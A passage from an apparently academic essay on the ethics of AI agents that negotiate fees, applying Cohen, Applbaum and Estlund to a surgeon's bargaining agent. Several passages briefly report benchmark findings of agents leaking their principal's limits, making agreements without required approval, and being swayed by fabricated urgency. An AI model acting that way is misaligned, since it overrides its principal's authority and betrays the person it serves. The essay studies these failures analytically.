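Because of competition, one developer may be unable to solve the problem alone. If every surgeon would leave for a rival product, a developer that chose a gentler default would lose its business and save the hospitals nothing. But every rival could reason the same way, and this reasoning can't justify a harmful practice. In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) discusses the excuse that if one person doesn't do the dirty work, someone else will. He thinks this claim may be true but doesn't justify much.

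The hospital also helps set the price. Its managers could get a better negotiator, or announce a fixed rate and refuse to haggle, but they may not think of this if they come to see £900 as what surgeons cost. Cohen imagines parents who make a far stranger version of this mistake. They tell their daughter's kidnapper that £5,000 is a lot of money but less than they paid to have her adenoids removed. They treat his demand as a fact even while talking to him, though he is the one person who could change it. When surgeons, developers and managers speak of the market rate, each may be accurately describing what the others do, but each leaves out their own choice.

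### Acting for somebody else

A human agent who got Ruth £900 might say that she was only doing her job. Ruth is entitled to look after herself, and her agent is supposed to look after her. An AI negotiator's developer could say the same on its behalf.

Applbaum examines this defence in lawyers, business managers, officials and others whose work is to take one side. He imagines a country called Badland, where everybody pursues their own advantage by any means the law does not penalize. In neighbouring Roland, people have the same desires, but each appoints a trustee to pursue them and serves as a trustee for someone else. One trustee sells her client's worthless painting and believes she has a duty to get the best price for it. The same manipulation and harm occur in both countries, but the people of Roland are proud of their virtue because they spend their days fulfilling their obligations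 to others.

Applbaum asks how a professional can have a duty to do for a client what it would be wrong to do for herself, and calls this the problem of hired hands. A promise to the client does not create such a duty, because a promise to wrong somebody has no moral force. Giving the act a more respectable name does not help either. A lawyer who deliberately causes a false belief may call this zealous advocacy, but she has still caused the false belief deliberately. Likewise, an AI negotiator that "optimizes the user's objective" has also moved £150 from the public to a well-paid surgeon.

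Applbaum also rejects the "no-hands" solution, which says that the role does the harm and the person who occupies it does not. He begins with a passage in which Montaigne says that the public good requires people to betray and lie, and proposes to leave such work to "more obedient and suppler people". An AI negotiator would be even more obedient. It also seems to make the no-hands solution literally true, because no person occupies the role of agent, but Ruth still chose to use it and receives the money, and a company still decided how it would bargain, so both could be responsible.

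Applbaum's argument is narrower than Cohen's. It concerns acts that would ordinarily be wrong, such as deception, coercion and violence, whereas people disagree about whether taking a high fee is wrong. It therefore gives no independent reason to think Ruth should accept less. His view implies that an agent may hold out for £900 on Ruth's behalf if she could rightly do so in person, but that hiring an agent does not make it right if she could not.

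A lawyer might object that agents have a special duty of loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) says that loyalty can be understood as "maximizing benefit to the principal above all else", and concludes that developers should train AI agents to be loyal except when this would break the law. It adds that an agent may breach this loyalty by putting its developer's idea of harmlessness above the principal's benefit. On this view, an AI negotiator that settled for £650 out of concern for patients would let Ruth down.

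*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* uses a much less demanding definition of loyalty. An agent is loyal if it never commits its principal to terms worse than her current limit, and the benchmark reports separately how much of the surplus the agent obtained. An agent that accepted £400 would therefore be as loyal as one that got £900. This definition suits an automatically scored test, but most people would feel let down by an agent that always accepted the minimum. The ordinary idea of loyalty probably lies somewhere between the two definitions.

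Even the most demanding duty of loyalty does not excuse Ruth, though it might excuse a human agent. Her agent owes the duty to her, and she can release the agent from it by saying that she wants only a reasonable fee. If a patient asks why she took £900, she can't reply that her agent had to get it for her, because the agent had to only as long as she wanted it to.

Delegation does make the question easier to avoid. An agent always speaks of its principal in the third person, as Cohen's British academics spoke of themselves. It can tell the hospital that the surgeon will not accept £650 without anyone having to say "I will not".

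Cohen also imagines a poor person telling a rich audience, matter-of-factly, that the audience will work less if taxes rise. Some listeners protest that they would at least like to try not to. Ruth might react the same way if she heard her agent tell the hospital that she would stay at home rather than work for less than £900. A simple version of Cohen's interpersonal test would have her read the transcript and ask whether she would have said the same things to a patient.

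The best defence of agents may be that they belong to a system in which each side has someone to press its case, so the outcome takes everyone's interests into account even though no single agent does. Applbaum separates several versions of this argument. The most ambitious is that it is best for everyone to pursue only their own side's aims. A more cautious version is that once some people do this, it is best that all do. The weakest is only that the institutions foresee and cancel out the harm that one-sided people do.

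The cautious version might be a good reason for the hospital to get an AI negotiator too. With two equally good agents, the fee might settle near £700, halfway between the two limits. But the argument does not support a fee of £900, which Ruth gets because the two sides are unequal. It also leaves out anyone without an agent, such as a patient on the waiting list. The hospital's negotiator protects the hospital's budget, which may not be enough to protect the patient.

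Applbaum sees more promise in an argument from fair play. People who willingly benefit from a shared practice must bear their share of its burdens, so perhaps they must also put up with the hard tactics it allows. If the hospital bargains ruthlessly with nurses and suppliers, it can hardly complain when Ruth's agent does the same to it. That seems right as a reply to the hospital's managers, but it is a poor reply to the patients, who did not choose those tactics and may have gained nothing from them.

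Applbaum also warns against confusing what a rule-maker may allow with what a person acting under the rules may do. A legislature could have good reasons to let surgeons negotiate their fees, because investigating what each would have accepted would be expensive and intrusive. It doesn't follow that Ruth is right to take £900. So even a successful defence of the bargaining rules would show only that the rules were just and that Ruth had a right to the money under them. To show that she also acted justly, her defender would need to argue that the rules work only if people like her ask for as much as they can get.

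### Traders, tenants and landlords

The same bargaining can be harmless between other people. Priya and Owen both deal in old cameras and are about equally well off. Priya would sell one of hers for as little as £400, Owen would pay up to £1,000, and her AI negotiator gets £900. The figures are the same as Ruth's, but no patient loses anything. Neither Priya nor Owen is close to being among the worst off, so the difference principle permits the transfer unless it affects people who are.

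Cohen allowed for something like this in a footnote, where he accepts that justice might be consistent with everyone pursuing their own gain "under abnormal conditions", for instance if people had identical talents and preferences and began with equal assets. Two similar traders come fairly close to those conditions, provided that each buys about as often as they sell and their agents are about equally good. If Priya's agent is always better and gains her an extra £250 on each of 100 sales a year, she will gain an extra £25,000 a year, and the two traders will not stay equal for long.

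In other cases, hard bargaining may even help the worse off. Dana is a poor tenant whose landlord owns 40 flats. He would accept £700 a month rather than find a new tenant, and she would pay up to £1,000 rather than move. Her AI negotiator gets the rent down to £720, taking £280 of the £300 surplus, a larger share than Ruth's agent took from the hospital. But if the landlord asks Dana to justify this, she can say that he is far richer and that she needs the money more, which Ruth could not say to her patients.

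If the landlord had the better agent, the rent might be £980 instead, and Dana would pay £3,120 more a year. His agent could be the same model as hers, with the same instruction to get the best price. An objection to maximizing as such would apply equally to both agents, but Cohen's applies only to the landlord's.

This defence of Dana has limits. If many tenants got such low rents, some landlords might sell their flats, and people even poorer than Dana might have nowhere to live. Also, a poor person does not always want to get the most money from a negotiation. The strikers Cohen mentions hold out partly for their self-respect, and because they do not want to collaborate with what they think is unfair. Dana might pay £980 to a struggling landlord but refuse to pay it to one who was exploiting her. An agent given only her £1,000 limit would accept the rent in both cases.

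*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* mentions Pine AI, an existing product that negotiates bills and handles complaints by telephone for consumers. If its users are mostly ordinary households and the companies they deal with are large, a default of getting the lowest bill may do more good than harm. The same paper mentions 11x.ai, whose agents conduct sales for businesses, where a default of getting the highest price could have the opposite effect. To tell whether its default is fair, a developer therefore needs to know who uses the agent and against whom, as well as what the instruction says.

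Giving everybody a good agent would not settle the matter either. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) discusses a proposal to treat access to AI agents as one of Rawls's primary goods. Every citizen would be entitled to a useful agent, even if others had better ones. Dana would benefit greatly from this. But if every surgeon also received a better agent, public hospitals would pay more for the same shifts. Wider access could make housing more equal but hospital pay less equal, and applying the difference principle would require judging the two effects together.

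It also matters whom Ruth bargains with. Suppose she works the shift at a private clinic whose wealthy owners keep whatever it saves on fees. The extra £250 now comes out of their profits. The government collects £100 of it in income tax but loses whatever tax the clinic would have paid on those profits. If the clinic does not pass the cost on to its patients, poorer people lose nothing and may gain a little. An AI negotiator that knew only Ruth's minimum fee and the weekends she was free would bargain the same way with the clinic as with the public hospital.

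## How the replies to Cohen apply to an AI negotiator, and the bargaining rules they support

If Ruth wanted to be able to defend the result, she would have to tell her agent more than her minimum fee and her free weekends. The additional information she should give it depends on which reply to Cohen she relies on. Cohen's critics were defending people who bargain for themselves, and most of their replies change when software does the bargaining.

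### The principal's reasons

Estlund defended people like Paul, who held out for $100,000 because his brother could not otherwise pursue music. Today's AI negotiators have no relatives to support, and probably no interests of their own to weigh against those of the worst off, but they can act on their principals' reasons. Suppose Ruth works weekends to help pay her father's carer, who costs £18,000 a year. After 40 percent tax, 50 shifts at £600 bring in that much, so she tells her agent to get £600 a shift.

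Ruth's case is a little weaker than Paul's. Paul would have stayed at his restaurant if offered less, whereas Ruth would work the shift for £400 and find the rest of the carer's wages elsewhere, so the £200 between £400 and £600 is not an incentive. She has to defend it by saying that a person may sometimes put her father ahead of strangers, which Estlund thinks Cohen must allow. Her father's care does not explain the £300 between £600 and £900.

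A surgeon who haggles in person may not know how much of her demand is for her father and how much comes from a dislike of losing. An agent needs an instruction, and "get as much as you can" does not mention a purpose. The appeal to prerogatives is therefore a reasonable defence of an agent that stops at a target, but a poor defence of one that maximizes. Ruth could object that she doesn't know how long her father will need care. That is a good reason to set the target above £600, but not to do without one. She could also set a target out of greed. If she sets it at £900 to pay for a second holiday home, the hospital is no better off than before.

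Delegation also weakens Thomas's complaint that a prerogative that shrinks as people get richer would make them keep thinking about how much better off they are than others. Ruth could leave the calculation to her agent. She would still lose the money, but she would not have to think about her position in society every time she agreed to work a Saturday.

### Instructions and logs

Williams objected that nobody could check whether people were complying with an egalitarian ethos. Omar could not know what Leah was thinking, but an auditor could read Ruth's instructions to her agent and a log of every offer it made or refused. If the instructions set the figure at £600 and the agent turned down £650, the auditor could see that it had held out for too much. This weakens Williams's objection, although the log would not show how exhausting Ruth finds her weekends or whether £600 gives her father's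 care the right weight. Thomas adds that collecting detailed information about people's motives would be intrusive and would probably violate a liberal right to privacy. That concern applies to Ruth's instructions, which might include her father's medical history.

Openness could also cost the principal money. In *Faithful Delegates?*, which introduces SovereignNegotiation-Bench, Liu (2026) measured how much an agent loses by revealing its principal's reservation price. A careful scripted agent obtained on average 70 percent of the surplus that a faithful agent could have won. When Liu added one sentence stating the principal's limit, the figure fell to zero, because the simulated opponent then offered exactly that limit and would not move. Liu made this opponent harsher than today's language models tend to be. Still, Ruth has good reason not to show the hospital her £400 as proof of her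 restraint.

She could publish her target and keep her minimum private, or let an auditor see the log and report only whether the agent followed its instructions. Someone would need to check the log because agents do not reliably follow instructions. Liu tested 17 openly available models, which revealed the principal's limit in 2 to 80 percent of negotiations. Liu tried extra prompting and a safeguard written in code on one model, and neither made the agent much more faithful.

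Publicity might make Rawls's principles apply to some AI negotiators. On Williams's account, those principles govern institutions because institutions are systems of public rules. If a developer publishes the default setting that 1,000 surgeons' agents follow, and anyone can check it, the default is something like a public rule. Estlund holds that people who are acting on the basic structure, and not merely within it, ought to shape it to satisfy Rawls's principles. A default for a whole profession might shape the basic structure, though one surgeon's instruction hardly does. A follower of Rawls can reply that a product is not a major institution if surgeons can stop using it whenever they like. That reply seems right while many products compete, but less so if hospitals and surgeons come to depend on one or two.

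### Freedom and inability

Lang and others objected that Cohen's ethos would leave people like Sarah, the reluctant doctor, too little freedom to choose their work. An AI negotiator has no career to choose, so the objection can only concern Ruth's freedom. Instructing the AI to stop at £600 does not take her away from a garden or force her into a hospital. She would work the shift for £400 anyway. The appeal to free choice of occupation therefore offers little support for the £900 fee.

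A broader appeal to liberty may be a better defence. In *Reciprocity, Self-interest, and Citizen Virtue in Justice as Fairness*, Lloyd asks whether virtuous citizens must set self-interest aside when they decide how to work or invest. She argues that Cohen's critique misunderstands Rawls's aims and the liberalism of his well-ordered society. If she is right, it may be permissible for Ruth to seek a high fee just because she wants the money. Using an AI negotiator doesn't affect the strength of this defence, which would apply equally if she haggled by telephone.

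Ruth's freedom does matter if somebody else limits what her agent will ask for. *AI Agents and the Law* warns that a company could give an agent secret instructions that conflict with the user's, which might breach the duty of loyalty. A developer that secretly capped the fees its agent would request for surgeons at £600 would be doing this, even if the cap helped patients. If the developer announced the cap, Ruth could decide whether to accept it, use another product or bargain for herself.

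Scheffler suggests that money might draw out effort that nothing else would. This barely applies to an AI negotiator, which does not need a share of the fee to work hard. If it bargains hard, that is largely because of how people trained and instructed it.

*Loyal Agents* shows how such training can work. One model replied to messages on a principal's behalf, and a second tried to reconstruct the principal's private information, which it had not seen, from the reply. The researchers rewarded the first model for useful replies and subtracted half of a score for how much the second could recover. The larger of the trained models leaked 31 to 44 percentage points less in single exchanges, and training also improved the models' task performance by up to 11 points.

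Researchers have also trained simpler agents to take the wellbeing of a whole group into account. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (2024) describes such agents gathering berries in a small simulated world. Short agents can see only the berries on the ground, tall agents can see only those in the trees, and they can learn to throw berries to one another. This task is very different from negotiating a surgeon's fee, but the work makes it harder for a developer to claim that an agent could only ever maximize for one side.

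Cohen hoped that education would change people's habits. Retraining a model is much quicker, but developers do not choose every disposition their models end up with. In the supply-chain simulations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the identity of a model's developer was a better predictor of which side would get more of the surplus than the model's capability tier. Quite possibly, nobody at those companies intended this. They could offer that as an excuse the first time someone measured the effect, but after that they could try to correct it.

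### Five rules for Ruth's agent

Ruth could give her agent any of the five rules in the table. The £900 fee comes from the original example, and £700 is halfway between the two limits. The other fees are based on the assumptions that the agent would get £800 if it didn't use the hospital's Saturday deadline, that Ruth's target is £600, and that the agent takes only a quarter of the surplus when the people on the other side are worse off than she is.

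| Rule | Fee | Ruth keeps after tax | Public saves over 50 shifts, compared with £900 | Who in the debate might support it | What the agent must know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum: take the most the law allows | £900 | £540 | £0 | Rawls, if obeying just rules is enough | Ruth's minimum and the law |
| Honest maximum: the same, but be honest and do not use the other side's vulnerability | £800 | £480 | £3,000 | Julius, if those who steer others for gain must be able to justify the result | Also which facts are vulnerabilities |
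| Target: stop at what the principal has reason to want | £600 | £360 | £9,000 | Estlund | Ruth's target and minimum |
| Equal split: divide the surplus in half | £700 | £420 | £6,000 | Those who think that bargainers owe each other reciprocity | Both sides' true limits |
| Sliding share: concede more to a worse-off counterparty | £550 | £330 | £10,500 | Cohen, with a limited prerogative | Both limits, who bears the cost, and how well off they are |

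Whatever the public saves, Ruth loses.

The legal maximum is the easiest rule to state, but an agent that follows it well still has to judge when to concede. One of Liu's scripted agents refused to make any concessions, and its opponents walked out in 97 percent of scenarios. Ruth's agent would presumably settle for £900 because asking for £1,000 might lose her the shift.

Honesty can benefit both sides. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulated an online market with and without warrants, which let sellers back their claims with money held in escrow. With warrants, average seller profit rose from 1,234 to 1,625 and the measure of buyers' benefit rose from 776 to 1,485, while counterfeit sales fell from about 46 to 14. Buyers who can trust a description make purchases they would otherwise avoid. But this evidence supports only honesty about the goods. If Ruth's agent ignores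 the Saturday deadline, the surplus stays at £600 and the hospital gets a larger share of it.

It is also hard to say what counts as using a vulnerability. The deadline puts the hospital under pressure, but it is also part of why the shift is worth £1,000 to the hospital. In a clearer case, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that someone who accepts the reasoning behind the difference principle must not use an employer's racism to get a higher salary than her colleagues, even if fighting racism is not one of her goals. An agent could follow a list of reasons it must not use, and its log would show whether it had mentioned them. The log would be less helpful if the agent exploited the deadline just by waiting. Shiffrin also thinks that people must not treat their scarce natural talents as a reason for claiming higher pay, which would rule out much more of Ruth's fee than the honest maximum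 does.

The target rule produces a lower fee than an equal split only because Ruth's target is modest. It also leaves open what the agent should do if the hospital first offers £650. Frye's distinction between offers and demands suggests that she could accept, since her agent has not pressed for the extra £50. Cohen would probably ask why she did not tell the hospital that £600 was enough.

Neither Cohen nor Estlund defends splitting each bargain equally. An equal split would give Ruth £700 from a struggling public hospital and £700 from a rich private clinic, and the difference principle gives no reason to treat the two alike. The obvious appeal of an equal split is that each side can tell the other that it took no more than it gave. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* found that people tended to trade within limits of fairness, while language models tended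 to make concessions to get their offers accepted.

Equal splits can also be wasteful when there is more than one thing to divide. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), two agents shared resources between projects with different needs. They asked for identical amounts of a resource in 12.5 percent of rounds, and in nearly half of those rounds they missed a better joint result. Suppose Ruth badly wants to finish by six and the hospital cares mostly about the fee. If their agents split the difference on both time and fee, she gets home late and the hospital still pays more than it needed to. Ruth and the hospital would both do better if she finished by six for a lower fee.

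The sliding share comes closest to what Cohen wanted, because it depends on who gains and who loses. If the agent takes three quarters of the surplus from richer counterparties, Ruth would charge the private clinic £850 for the shift. But the clinic might claim to be poor. *Loyal Agents* reports that GPT-5.5 changed its financial recommendations in response to fabricated endorsements and false urgency, even though it had information about its users' ready money. A story about a ward that might close could work just as well. Ruth could limit this risk by using crude categories, such as one share for public hospitals and another for private clinics, though she would then overcharge a poor clinic and undercharge a rich one.

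### Loyalty and the principal's consent

The four rules that restrain Ruth's agent would cost her between £3,000 and £10,500 a year after tax, so she might ask whether the agent is working for her. In law, an agent is a fiduciary, someone with a duty to act for another person's benefit. *Governing AI Agents* quotes the legal scholar DeMott as writing that a fiduciary's duties "go beyond mere fairness and honesty" and require furthering the beneficiary's best interests.

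*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational agents should be fiduciaries too. It says that such an agent might refuse some of its user's requests, but its example is a request for advice on self-harm, where refusing protects the user. That example does not permit an agent to accept £550 from a hospital for the patients' sake when Ruth has asked for more.

The conflict disappears if Ruth wants restraint. An agent told to stop at £600 would be disobeying her if it pushed for £900. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* treats helpfulness towards the other side as a failure, but the failure it describes is abandoning the principal's stated position, and Ruth's position could be £600. She would still need the agent to keep her secrets and resist manipulation. Otherwise the hospital might learn that she would work for £400 and refuse to pay more.

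Some people would choose restraint without being asked. One participant in Anthropic's Project Deal told Claude that he wanted to "facilitate trade" and help colleagues explore their hobbies. Others might never think about it unless the agent asked. Anthropic's constitution says Claude should interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and should look for the goals and unstated standards behind them. It also says Claude should respect users' right to make decisions within their own purview, though it may voice concerns. If Ruth asks only for "a good fee", an agent that followed this advice would have no obvious reason to assume she meant either £900 or £550. It could ask whether she had an amount in mind and whether it mattered to her who was paying.

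Liu's benchmark includes a way to record the answer. The principal sets one figure at or above which the agent may accept without asking, and a lower one below which it may never accept. The agent must ask about any offer between the two. If Ruth set these at £600 and £400, the agent would check with her before accepting £500. But in 2 to 23 percent of negotiations, the models made an agreement or shared a protected document without the approval they needed.

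Consent has another limit, which doesn't arise in Ruth's case because the money is hers. A hospital manager cannot be as generous with the hospital's budget, and a pension fund manager who told the fund's agent to bargain less hard with a struggling tenant would be giving away pensioners' money. Unless the pensioners had agreed, the manager might not be entitled to choose more restraint than the honest maximum.

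### When the other side does not hold back

Suppose Ruth's agent proposes an equal split and honestly says her minimum is £400. The hospital's agent is under orders to pay as little as possible, so it says the hospital cannot go above £600, when the true limit is £1,000. The midpoint is then £500, which gives Ruth £100 of the surplus and the hospital £500, instead of £300 each. If Ruth's agent had expected this and claimed her minimum was £800, the two agents would have found no price that both sides could accept, and the shift would have gone unfilled.

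Agents that began as general assistants may be especially easy to exploit. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) observes that transparency, agreeableness and eagerness to reach consensus are useful in an assistant but make an agent predictable when it bargains for someone. But an agent can show restraint without any of these habits. With a £600 target and a £400 minimum, it can keep the minimum secret and repeatedly refuse £550.

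Whether Ruth should go on holding back depends partly on who benefits. If the hospital's agent bargains her down to £500 and the hospital spends the savings on patients, Cohen would see little reason for her to retaliate, because she would be taking the money back from people worse off than she is. Dana, the poor tenant, would be subsidizing a much richer man if her agent held back while her landlord's did not. Neither Cohen nor Estlund would ask that of her, and the sliding share already allows her to bargain hard.

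Reciprocity matters more between equals, such as the camera dealers Priya and Owen. On a view like the one in Lister's *Publicity, reciprocity, and incentives* (2019), Priya could tell her agent to split the surplus with agents that do the same and to bargain normally with the rest. She still shouldn't let the agent lie or take advantage of someone in desperate need.

Conditional restraint can break down if each agent mistakes the other's firmness for bad faith. In his lectures, Cohen imagined Soviet generals telling the leaders of Lithuania's independence movement to give up, because otherwise the army would intervene and there would be widespread bloodshed. The Lithuanians could reply that the generals should give up, because the movement would persist and there would be bloodshed if the army intervened. Each side treats only the other's refusal as a choice and takes its own as a fixed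 fact. Two agents with orders not to give way could keep arguing like this without reaching agreement. Cohen's remedy was for each side to justify its refusal to the other, but an agent whose only reason is its instructions would have to ask its principal for a better one.

A neutral third party could collect both limits in confidence and announce only the price, but either side could still lie about its limit, and an honest limit would not stay secret for long. If the hospital knows that £700 is the midpoint and that its own limit was £1,000, it can work out that Ruth's minimum was £400, and it could offer her that the following weekend. An auditor might be able to check the hospital's limit against its budget, but no document records the least that Ruth would accept.

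The target rule can be followed without this information. If the hospital's agent will not go above £500, which is £100 over Ruth's minimum, her agent can ask her whether to accept or wait for a better offer.
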